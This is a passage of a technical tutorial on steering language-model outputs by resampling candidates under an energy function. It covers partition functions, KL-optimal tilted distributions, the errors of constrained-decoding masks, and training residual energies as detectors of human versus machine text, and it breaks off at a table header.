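# Steering a language model with an energy function by resampling its own outputs

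## Language models, energy functions and the difficulty of sampling

Resampling with an energy function controls what a language model writes without retraining it. The model produces several candidate texts, a separate function gives each finished text a number called its energy, and a random draw picks one candidate, favouring those with low energy. The energy can represent almost anything a program can compute from a text, such as a classifier's estimate that a person wrote it or a penalty for a missing keyword. The method combines the language model, a probability model that is easy to sample from but builds a text one small piece at a time, with a second probability model that scores whole texts but cannot be sampled from directly.

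### Next-token probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every possible text. It treats a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them. Most current models are autoregressive: they work from left to right, and at each position they compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens already there. The probability of a text $x$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is the product of these next-token probabilities:

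$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If a model gives "The" a probability of 0.1 as the first token, "cat" 0.02 after "The", and "slept" 0.05 after "The cat", the probability of the three together is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0001. The vocabulary also contains a marker for the end of a text. Ou (2022) explains in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* that without this marker, the probabilities of all texts of any single length would sum to one, so the total over all lengths would be infinite.

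The neural network inside the model outputs a raw score for each token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Sampling is then simple. A program draws a token with these probabilities, appends it, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats until it draws the end marker. The resulting text is an exact draw from $p(x)$.

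Users often adjust the probabilities before drawing a token. The temperature, $\tau$, is a positive number that divides every score before the softmax. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the leading tokens, and values above 1 spread it out. As $\tau$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens at each step, sets the probabilities of all others to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0, which gives the following results.

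| Setting | Token a (score 3) | Token b (score 2) | Token c (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |

A low temperature makes token c rare. The top-k restriction makes it impossible, along with every text that has c at that position.

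### Local and global normalisation

The softmax, the temperature and the top-k restriction all rescale probabilities at one position at a time, which is called local normalisation. Global normalisation instead adjusts the probabilities of complete texts and rescales once, over all texts together. The two methods give different distributions.

Suppose a model starts a two-token text with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). A has three equally likely continuations and B has only one, so the four complete texts have probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. A temperature of 0.5 squares each next-token probability and rescales at each position, which gives A a first-token probability of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), about 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts instead gives the three A texts 0.04 each and the B text 0.16, and after rescaling once across all four texts, B has a probability of about 57%.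 Karan and Du (2025) describe the general pattern in *Reasoning with Sampling*: whole-text sharpening favours tokens with a few very likely continuations, while low temperature favours tokens with many unlikely ones.

A short formula in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows where the difference comes from. With $\alpha = 1/\tau$, the two distributions are

$$\text{local: } \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\prod_t Z_t(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})} \qquad\qquad \text{global: } \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{Z}$$

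Here $Z_t$ is the sum used to rescale the scores at position $t$. Because it depends on the tokens chosen so far, local normalisation divides different texts by different numbers, whereas global normalisation divides them all by the same $Z$ and so preserves their relative scores.

The top-k restriction has the same side effect. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, give a four-symbol example in which the original model assigns "ab" a higher probability than "ba" and the locally normalised version reverses that order, although the restriction removes neither text. This distortion isn't necessarily a defect, since the locally normalised version produced text closer to human writing in most of their tests on Pythia, a family of small open models.

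### Why score a finished text

Many of the properties people want in a text depend on the whole text. Each sentence of a story can be likely given the ones before it, while the story as a whole says the same thing twice or has a dead character speak. A requirement to mention a product name exactly three times also applies to the whole text. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning*, call this weakness of token-by-token models a form of myopia, whose symptoms include duplicated material and broken long-distance consistency. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, add the problem of exposure bias, which arises because the model continues human text in training but continues its own text in use, including its mistakes.

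Autoregressive models can still represent such properties. As Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) stress in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, the product rule above can express any probability distribution over texts. A good enough next-token model would therefore already take the ending into account when choosing the first word. A popular argument to the contrary is that errors compound. If each token goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, a text of $T$ tokens is free of error with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$, which is under 1% for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 500 tokens. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, accepts the algebra but doubts the assumptions that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to recover from. Autoregressive models now routinely work autonomously for long stretches, which is hard to reconcile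 with this pessimistic argument.

The better reason to score whole texts is practical, since checking a finished object is often much easier than building the check into every step of its production. Miranda's example is the core of Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The core takes a complete proof and returns valid or invalid, which can be read as an energy of zero or infinity.

### Energy and the partition function

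An energy function, in the definition of *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), is any function that takes a text and returns a real number. Low energy means a more wanted text. To turn energies into probabilities, one exponentiates their negatives and divides by the total:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} e^{-E(x')}$$

The sum $Z$ is the partition function. If there are only three possible texts, with energies 0, 1 and 2, the exponentials are 1, 0.368 and 0.135, $Z$ is 1.503, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

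For real texts, the partition function has a term for every possible sequence of tokens. Deng and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens, so their sum has $50{,}096^{40}$ terms, or about $10^{188}$. A machine that had scored a billion billion texts per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{36}$ of them. An autoregressive model also has to normalise, but it does so one position at a time, summing 50,096 terms at each of the 40 positions, or about two million in all.

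Not knowing $Z$ would be tolerable if one could still draw samples, but sampling requires the same kind of sum. To write from left to right, a program needs the probability of each possible first token, which is proportional to the summed weight of every text beginning with that token. Blondel and colleagues give an exact method for converting an energy-based model into an autoregressive one, which adds to each token's own score the logarithm of the summed weight of everything that could follow. The calculation must start at the last position and work backwards through every possible beginning, so it is infeasible for texts of realistic length.

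Approximate methods such as Gibbs sampling can avoid the sum, but they can still require a lot of computation. Gibbs sampling starts from some text and redraws one token at a time, given all the others. Redrawing one token requires computing the energy once for each word in the vocabulary, so a single pass over a 40-token text takes two million evaluations of the energy function, which may be a large neural network. Image models often use samplers that follow the gradient of the energy, but Ou notes that this gradient is not well defined for text, because text is discrete.

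The partition function $Z$ cancels when one compares the probabilities of two texts. For example, a text with energy 1 is $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable as a text with energy 2, whatever the value of $Z$. A sampler can therefore choose among a few candidates without computing $Z$. The candidates must be reasonable text, however, and tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary would almost always form gibberish. A pretrained autoregressive model is the natural source of candidates.

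### Perplexity and KL divergence

Two measures recur in the experiments on this method. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts a given text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8.

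A perplexity of 2.8 means that, on average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing evenly among 2.8 tokens. Lower perplexity on human-written text means a better model of that text. Researchers also use perplexity to rate the fluency of generated text, but this is less reliable because a more probable text is not always a better one. Computing an energy-based model's perplexity requires an estimate of its partition function. Deng and colleagues derived upper and lower estimates from samples to compare their model with ordinary ones, but these estimates are guaranteed to hold only when the number of samples is large enough.

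The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution $P$ has moved from another, $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a model has only two possible replies, one polite and one not. The model gives the polite reply half the time, and a steered version gives it 90% of the time. The divergence of the steered version from the original is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

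The divergence is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. A divergence of zero means the distributions are identical. The order of the distributions matters, and swapping the two in this example gives 0.51. If $Q$ gives zero probability to a text that $P$ can produce, the divergence is infinite, and the top-k restriction creates such zeros. Small differences at each token can also add up over a text. Gareev and colleagues proved that for some models the divergence between locally and globally normalised top-k sampling grows in proportion to the maximum length.

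### Whole-text models before 2020

Whole-text scoring is older than neural language models. Chen and Rosenfeld (1999), in *Efficient sampling and feature selection in whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, argued that word-by-word prediction is poorly suited to expressing facts about a whole sentence. Zhu, Chen and Rosenfeld (1999), in *Linguistic features for whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, scored sentences on features that could be any computable property. Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu (2001) gave the fullest statement of the approach in *Whole-sentence exponential language models*. The gains were tiny. Ou puts the relative improvement at 1% in perplexity and 0.4% in the word error rate of a speech recogniser. Neural networks brought larger gains. Wang and Ou (2017), in *Learning neural trans-dimensional random field language models with noise-contrastive estimation*,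 multiplied an autoregressive network's probability by the exponential of a second network's score. They used the result to rescore a speech recogniser's guesses, and it clearly outperformed autoregressive networks alone. Parshakova and colleagues combined an autoregressive model with hand-chosen features and called the result a global autoregressive model. They tested it on artificial strings of 30 binary digits that contained a fixed pattern, and it helped considerably when training data were scarce. Sampling from it was slow, so they trained a second autoregressive model to imitate it. Deng and colleagues credit the work above from 2001 onwards with the formula behind their own residual energy-based model of 2020. They added a large pretrained transformer as the energy function and a way of generating new text by resampling the autoregressive model's own outputs.

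## The distribution that combines a language model with an energy

Resampling a language model's outputs aims at a particular probability distribution over complete texts. Let $b(x)$ be the probability of text $x$ under the base model, the pretrained autoregressive model that writes the candidates and stays unchanged throughout. Let $E(x)$ be the energy of the text. The target is

$$p(x) = \frac{b(x)\, e^{-E(x)/\lambda}}{Z_\lambda}, \qquad Z_\lambda = \sum_{x'} b(x')\, e^{-E(x')/\lambda}$$

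This is the combined distribution. Deng and colleagues call it the joint model, and other papers call it the tilted distribution.

The factor $b(x)$ keeps the result close to ordinary language. A string of gibberish may have a low energy, but it stays improbable if the base model almost never generates it. The exponential factor raises or lowers each text's probability according to its energy. The positive number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. A small $\lambda$ magnifies differences in energy, while a large $\lambda$ leaves the base model nearly unchanged. From here on, $\lambda$ is 1 unless stated otherwise. The partition function $Z_\lambda$ is now the average of the exponential factor over texts drawn from the base model, so we can estimate it by sampling. When the model continues a prompt, $b(x)$ is the probability of the continuation given the prompt, and each prompt has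 its own partition function.

The partition function again cancels when one compares two texts:

$$\frac{p(x)}{p(y)} = \frac{b(x)}{b(y)}\, e^{-(E(x)-E(y))/\lambda}$$

Only differences in energy affect the combined distribution, so adding 10 to every energy leaves it unchanged. Two texts with the same energy keep the relative odds they have under the base model. If the base model produces one of them three times as often as the other, that text is also three times as likely under the combined distribution.

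Several requirements can be imposed together by adding their energies, which multiplies their exponential factors. Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that separately trained energies have no common scale, so someone has to choose a weight for each.

### A worked example with four texts

Suppose the base model can write only four texts.

| Text | Base probability | Energy | $e^{-E}$ | Product | New probability |
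|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.068 | 0.146 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.110 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.323 |
| D | 0.05 | −1 | 2.718 | 0.136 | 0.293 |

The products sum to 0.464, which is the partition function. Dividing each product by this sum gives the last column. Text D was a tenth as likely as A under the base model and is now twice as likely, because its energy is 3 lower than A's, which multiplies its odds relative to A by $e^3 \approx 20$. D has the lowest energy, but C is the most probable text because the base model gives D such a low probability.

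The KL divergence of the new distribution from the base model is 0.53 nats. The four texts contribute −0.180, −0.055, 0.248 and 0.518 nats, in order.

Other values of $\lambda$ give the following results.

| $\lambda$ | A | B | C | D | Average energy | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (base model) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.304 | 0.251 | 0.138 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
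| 1 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.264 | 0.649 | −0.55 | 1.65 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 3.00 |

As steering gets stronger, it takes more nats to lower the average energy by the same amount. The first 0.12 nats lower it by 0.47, but a drop of about that size at the strongest-steering end of the table takes 1.34 nats.

### Hard constraints

An energy can express a requirement that allows no exceptions, such as a ban on a word, by being infinite for every text that breaks it and zero for every text that meets it. The exponential factor is then 0 or 1, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Banning text A in the example leaves B, C and D with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in the same 6:3:1 ratio as before. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, consider a dialogue system that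 must never swear. The probabilities of all replies without a swear word are multiplied by the same constant, so the constraint by itself does not make the model degenerate.

The partition function $Z$ of a hard constraint is the probability that a text sampled from the base model satisfies it. The combined distribution divides the probability of every permitted text by $Z$, so its KL divergence from the base model is $-\ln Z$. For the ban on A, this divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. For a constraint that the base model satisfies once in a thousand texts, it is 6.9 nats. If the base model never satisfies the constraint, $Z$ is zero and the combined distribution does not exist.

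A finite penalty can still leave a requirement mostly unmet. Suppose the base model meets a requirement 1% of the time, and the energy is −1 for success and 0 for failure. The combined distribution meets it only 2.7% of the time at $\lambda = 1$, but 99.6% of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$. Dai and Du describe the limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero, where this kind of pass-or-fail energy becomes the hard constraint.

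### The closest distribution with given averages

The formula may look like one arbitrary way among many to mix a probability with a score. Two different problems lead to it, however.

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) start from constraints on the average properties of a model's outputs. For example, a user might want every text to be about sport and half of the texts to mention a woman. The second constraint applies to the whole collection of outputs, so no single text can satisfy or violate it. Many distributions meet both constraints, and Khalifa et al. look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model, to keep as much of its fluency as possible.

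Let $f_1, \dots, f_K$ be the features whose averages the user fixes, and consider an energy that is a weighted sum of them, $E(x) = \sum_i w_i f_i(x)$. Suppose that for some choice of weights the combined distribution $p$ has the required averages. A short proof in Dymetman (2026), *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that $p$ is then the answer. For any other distribution $q$ with the same averages,

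$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, b) = \sum_x q(x) \ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + \sum_x q(x) \ln\frac{p(x)}{b(x)}$$

The first sum is $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$. In the second, $\ln(p(x)/b(x))$ equals $-\sum_i w_i f_i(x) - \ln Z$, so its average depends only on the averages of the features. These are the same under $q$ and $p$, and the second sum therefore equals $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, b)$. This gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, b) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, b)$$

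A KL divergence is never negative, so every rival $q$ is further from the base model than $p$ is.

In the four-text example, the combined distribution has an average energy of 0.24 and a KL divergence from the base model of 0.53 nats. A cruder method reaches the same average energy by returning a sample from the base model 55% of the time and text D the other 45%, but its KL divergence is 0.77 nats.

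The requested averages determine the weights. If the base model mentions a woman in 20% of its texts and the user wants 50%, the odds must rise fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. Texts that mention a woman therefore get an energy of $-\ln 4 \approx -1.39$, and all others get zero.

The proof assumes that suitable weights exist, but they may not. The required averages may be impossible, as when we ask for an average energy of −2 over the four texts, whose lowest energy is −1. They may also lie at the edge of the possible range. Only a distribution that always returns D has an average energy of exactly −1, and no finite weight produces it. Requiring every text to be about sport raises the same problem. Khalifa and colleagues show that finite weights can still come as close as one likes, and that the exact solution multiplies the base model by a test that excludes the forbidden texts. For averages strictly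 inside the possible range, Dymetman proves that suitable weights always exist, provided the partition function is finite for every choice of weights.

Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q)$ instead of $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, b)$ would divide the base probability by a linear function of the features, with no exponential. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization*, prefer $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, b)$ because it is infinite if $q$ gives any probability to a text that the base model cannot write. The solution therefore includes only texts that the base model can write, and they consider most of these good. However low its energy, a text with a base probability of zero keeps a probability of zero.

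They set the averages of measures such as repetition and coherence to those of human writing, and prove that the solution then predicts human text better than the base model does. This follows from the identity above when $q$ is the distribution of human text. The average log-probability improves by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, b)$, the divergence of the solution from the base model. The guarantee depends on matching the human averages exactly, so it doesn't carry over to an energy chosen in some other way.

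### The best trade of reward against KL divergence

The second problem starts from a price. A reward is a negative energy, and each nat of KL divergence from the base model costs $\lambda$ units of reward. The task is to find the distribution $q$ with the highest average reward after paying that cost. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the proof in two lines. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms,

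$$\mathbb{E}_q[-E(x)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, b) = -\lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \lambda \ln Z_\lambda$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so the best choice is $q = p$, which makes $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ zero.

With the four texts and $\lambda = 1$, the combined distribution has an average reward of −0.24 and a divergence of 0.53 from the base model, so it scores −0.24 − 0.53 = −0.77, which is $\ln 0.464$. The base model has zero divergence and scores −1.25. Always returning D gives a reward of 1 and a divergence of 3.00, for a score of −2.00.

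*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) instead fixes a budget for the divergence and maximises reward within it. The solution has the same form, with $\lambda$ determined by the budget. In the example, a budget of 0.53 nats corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. Above 3.00 nats, the budget no longer restricts the solution, which puts all its probability on D.

Without the KL term, the best distribution puts all its probability on the text or texts with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this outcome distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They argue that a full distribution is useful even for tasks such as translation, where a single best output might seem enough, because it also shows how uncertain the model is and because the single most probable output is often poor.

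The proof also requires a finite partition function. Suppose texts of $n$ tokens have a total base probability of $2^{-n}$, and the energy falls by 1 with each token. At $\lambda = 1$ the terms of the partition function are $(e/2)^n$, which grow without limit. Writing only texts of length $n$ then earns a reward of $n$ with a KL penalty of $0.69n$. The difference grows with $n$, so no optimum exists. At $\lambda = 2$ the penalty doubles, the sum is finite, and an optimum exists. Dymetman notes that the partition function is always finite if the number of possible texts is finite or the reward has an upper limit. Capping the length of texts meets the first condition.

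The exponential comes from measuring distance by KL divergence. Dai and Du give the solutions for a wider family of divergences, in which power laws replace the exponential. With half the chi-squared divergence, a text's multiplier rises linearly with its reward and cannot fall below zero. The four texts would get probabilities of 0.125, 0.375, 0.338 and 0.163, so the rare text D gains much less than under the exponential. Stronger steering under this rule would remove A, whereas the exponential never reduces the probability of a text with finite energy to zero.

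This second derivation connects resampling to a common way of training chatbots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises reward minus a KL penalty, so its ideal result is also the combined distribution. Training approximates that distribution by changing the model's parameters, while resampling approximates it when the model is used. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior belief and the exponential factor as the evidence. This reading is literal if the energy is $-\ln c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is the true probability that text $x$ has some property, because the combined distribution is then the base model's distribution given that the property holds. The practical lesson they draw is to separate two kinds of failure. The target may be wrong because the energy doesn't measure what people want, or the method may not come close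 enough to the target.

### The exact next-token probabilities

Any distribution over texts has next-token probabilities, so in principle a program could write from the combined distribution one token at a time. For an unfinished text, let $V$ be the average of $e^{-E(x)/\lambda}$ over all the ways the base model might finish it. The exact rule, which Deng and colleagues give for $\lambda = 1$, is

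$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = b(x_t \mid x_{<t})\, \frac{V(x_{\le t})}{V(x_{<t})}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, and $x_{\le t}$ also includes the token at $t$. Each token's base probability rises if the texts it leads to have lower energy than the average from that point, and falls if they have higher energy. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text cancels the intermediate values of $V$. The result is the base probability times $e^{-E(x)/\lambda}/Z_\lambda$, as required, because $V$ equals $e^{-E(x)/\lambda}$ for a finished text and $Z_\lambda$ before the first token.

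Suppose that texts A and D begin with "Yesterday" and texts B and C with "Today". The base model starts with "Yesterday" 55% of the time. Averaging $e^{-E}$ over the possible endings gives $V = 0.370$ after "Yesterday" and $V = 0.579$ after "Today". The exact probability of "Yesterday" is therefore 0.55 × 0.370/0.464, or about 0.439, which equals the sum of the probabilities of A and D.

For a hard constraint, $V$ is the probability that the base model will finish the text in a permitted way. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) calls this the survival probability and derives the rule from Bayes' theorem.

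Computing $V$ is difficult because, like the partition function, it requires a sum over far too many texts. Sampling some of the endings gives an estimate, but this takes a lot of computation. If a program considered just ten tokens at each position and sampled 100 endings for each, it would write and score about 40,000 endings to produce one continuation of 40 tokens. Deng and colleagues judged this approach impractical for generation and used it only to examine their model's behaviour. At the last position, where there are no endings left to average over, they computed the probabilities exactly and used them to check their estimates. An efficient general method is unlikely even for hard constraints with a simple structure. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, prove that computing $V$ exactly is #P-hard for context-free grammars, the kind of rules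 that describe nested brackets or program code. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The result holds even for a base model that ignores context. Practical methods therefore estimate $V$.

### Why scoring each token in isolation gives a different distribution

A shortcut that applies the energy only where its effect is already visible, and rescales the probabilities at each position, can produce a distribution that differs from the target. In the example, the first word alone has no energy, so this method would leave "Yesterday" at 55% and use the energies only to choose the ending.

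| Text | Combined distribution | Energy applied only at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.146 | 0.183 |
| B | 0.238 | 0.191 |
| C | 0.323 | 0.259 |
| D | 0.293 | 0.367 |

Text A has the highest energy of the four, but the shortcut gives it a higher probability than the target does. A and D both begin with "Yesterday", and the shortcut does not take into account that this is on average the worse first word. As with a low temperature, rescaling at each position divides different texts by different numbers.

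The effect is clearest with hard constraints. Software that forces a model to produce valid code or data usually masks tokens, which means that at each step it removes those that would immediately break the rules and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits, all equally likely under the base model. The rules permit 17 of the 32 strings, 00000 and the 16 that begin with 1, so each should have a probability of 1/17. Masking permits both digits at the first step and gives each a probability of 1/2. After a 0, every later digit must also be 0, so 00000 gets half of the probability. The exact rule would start with 0 with a probability of only 1/17, because it accounts for the fact that only one of the 16 strings beginning with 0 is valid, while all 16 beginning with 1 are.

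Nie and colleagues prove that masking is exact only when every permitted token has the same chance of leading to a valid text. For energies that are not hard constraints, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows a similar special case. If tokens are independent and the reward is an average of separate token rewards, reweighting tokens individually gives the same distribution as reweighting whole texts, once $\lambda$ is adjusted for length. Neither condition holds for ordinary language or for the properties that require a whole-text score.

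The error can be very large in real models. Nie and colleagues measured it by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. This distance is 0 for identical distributions, 1 for distributions with no text in common, and 0.11 for the two columns above. When they tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on strings of 16 balanced brackets nested at most three deep, the distance between masking and the target was 0.996. This is an extreme case, since the base model produced a valid string only about once in ten million attempts. For sets of 3 to 24 valid strings in JSON, a common data format, the distance was between 0.17 and 0.68.

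## Where the energy comes from and what it measures

The formula for the combined distribution works with any energy function, so the choice of energy determines which texts resampling makes more likely. Researchers have taken energies from four main sources.

| Source of the energy | What a low energy indicates | What the energy leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained to tell human text from machine text | The text looks less like the base model's usual output | Truth, usefulness, and texts unlike any in its training data |
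| Weighted sum of text metrics | Repetition, coherence and similar measures move towards human averages | Everything nobody chose to measure |
| Attribute classifier or yes-or-no test | The text has, or probably has, one particular property | All other properties, including fluency |
| Reward model trained on human preferences | People would probably prefer this text | Faults that the raters missed, and texts unlike those they compared |

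### Metrics, tests and rewards

Ji and colleagues fit the weights for repetition, coherence, diversity and information content once, on a small development set. They draw texts from the base model and average each measure over them, counting each text in proportion to $e^{-E(x)}$. They then adjust the weights until these averages match those of human text. The fit controls only averages. If repetition has a positive weight, a text with less repetition always gets a lower energy, other things being equal, even if it already repeats itself less than people do.

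For an attribute such as a positive tone, the energy is the $-\ln c(x)$ from the Bayesian reading above, with a classifier's estimate in place of the true probability. A yes-or-no test gives a definite answer instead of an estimate. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) mentions two common ones, unit tests for a program and checking a mathematical answer against the known solution. These tests are exact only about what they check, so a program can pass every unit test and still fail on an untested input, and a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning.

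Reward models cover qualities that are hard to define in a program, such as helpfulness. People compare two replies to the same prompt, and a network learns to score replies so that the scores predict which one people prefer. In the usual formulation, with the energy equal to the negative reward, people prefer reply $x$ to reply $y$ with probability $1/(1+e^{E(x)-E(y)})$. A reply with energy lower by 1 therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. The comparisons determine only differences in energy between replies to the same prompt, and resampling uses only those differences.

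### Training a residual energy by noise contrastive estimation

Unlike the other three sources, the human-or-machine classifier is meant to correct the base model's errors. It provides a residual energy, trained on what a fixed base model gets wrong, so that the combined distribution comes closer to human text.

The obvious training method is maximum likelihood, which makes human text as probable as possible under the combined distribution. Dai and Du show that each training step then lowers the energy of human texts and raises the energy of texts sampled from the combined distribution. Those samples are hard to get. Deng and colleagues instead used noise contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010. This method trains the energy function to tell real data from "noise", which here means text written by the base model. Because the noise never changes, Deng and colleagues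 could generate it in advance, and they prepared 16 continuations of each prompt for news and 128 for books.

Suppose we shuffle equal numbers of human and base-model texts and ask where each one came from. If human text has the distribution $p(x)$, Bayes' rule gives a probability of human origin of $p(x)/(p(x)+b(x))$. The residual model sets $p(x) = b(x)\,e^{-E(x)}$, and the base probability cancels:

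$$P(\text{human} \mid x) = \frac{b(x)\,e^{-E(x)}}{b(x)\,e^{-E(x)} + b(x)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{E(x)}}$$

The partition function is missing because the network can absorb its logarithm into the energy as a constant. Writing $d(x)$ for the true distribution of human text, training then maximises the average log-probability of the right answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim d}\left[\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{E(x)}}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim b}\left[\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-E(x)}}\right]$$

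This is the standard objective for a two-way classifier, so training a residual energy is the same task as training a detector of machine-written text. An energy of 0 means even odds that a person wrote the text, and an energy of −2 means an 88% chance.

### When the training recovers human text

Deng and colleagues state a theorem about the best possible energy. A particular text $x$ contributes $d(x)\ln q + b(x)\ln(1-q)$ to the objective, where $q$ is the classifier's probability that it is human. This is largest when $q = d(x)/(d(x)+b(x))$, and setting $q = 1/(1+e^{E(x)})$ gives

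$$e^{-E(x)} = \frac{d(x)}{b(x)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b(x)\,e^{-E(x)} = d(x)$$

With the best possible classifier, the combined distribution is exactly the distribution of human text. If people write some text three times as often as the base model does, this classifier gives it a 75% probability of being human. Its energy is then $-\ln 3 \approx -1.1$, and the exponential factor triples its probability. The products of the base model's probabilities and these factors already sum to one, so the partition function is 1.

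The theorem has three premises. The first is that the base model and human writers can produce the same texts. An unrestricted softmax never gives a token exactly zero probability, so an ordinary base model can produce any human text, however rarely. The second is that the network is flexible enough to represent the ideal energy. The base model doesn't need this flexibility and could in theory be poor. The third is unlimited training data, which is the premise furthest from being met in practice. A text that the base model writes once in $10^{30}$ attempts, and that people never write, will not appear in any training set, so its energy is a guess. Because training may also stop short of the optimum, Deng and colleagues still estimated the partition function when they measured perplexity.

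Every prompt also has its own partition function. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, proved that the two-way objective is guaranteed to find the right answer only if one energy function can make all these partition functions equal to the same constant. With the vocabulary of Deng and colleagues, there are about $10^{564}$ possible prompts of 120 tokens. A large network may come close to meeting this condition, but it isn't guaranteed to.

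Ma and Collins also analysed a ranking objective that avoids this condition. The network receives one human text $x_0$ hidden among $K$ noise texts and has to find it. When the noise comes from the base model, the probability of the right choice is

$$\frac{e^{-E(x_0)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{K} e^{-E(x_k)}}$$

Any constant that depends only on the prompt cancels, and the guarantee holds for every $K \ge 1$. Dai and Du point out the drawback that the partition function has to be estimated separately. Resampling doesn't need the partition function, and it picks among its candidates with a formula of this same form, so the ranking objective trains the energy for the choice it will be used to make.

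### What the classifiers learned

Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, tested how well real classifiers could tell human-written blocks of 160 tokens from partly machine-written ones. In the partly machine-written blocks, a language model with 203 million parameters had generated 20 or 40 tokens at one end, with the rest human-written. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. For each test, they trained a fresh copy of the language model from a different random starting point, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising the quirks of one copy.

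A transformer classifier about as large as the language model reached an accuracy of 91.7% on books, 88.4% on news and 76.4% on Wikipedia, the smallest of the three collections. A classifier that summed a learned score for each token, ignoring order, reached between 56% and 60%. The language model's own probability did no better as a score, at 57.1%, 50.8% and 50.5%. The large classifier therefore learned information that the language model's probability hardly contains, which is what a residual energy is supposed to add.

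These figures also give a lower limit on how far the language model's text was from human writing. No classifier can have an accuracy above $(1+\delta)/2$, where $\delta$ is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. An accuracy of 91.7% implies a distance of at least 0.83 on books, and 88.4% implies at least 0.77 on news.

The classifiers transferred less well to other kinds of text. The columns in the next table show the source of the test texts, including the training data of the language model that wrote half of them.

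| Classifier trained on | Books | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
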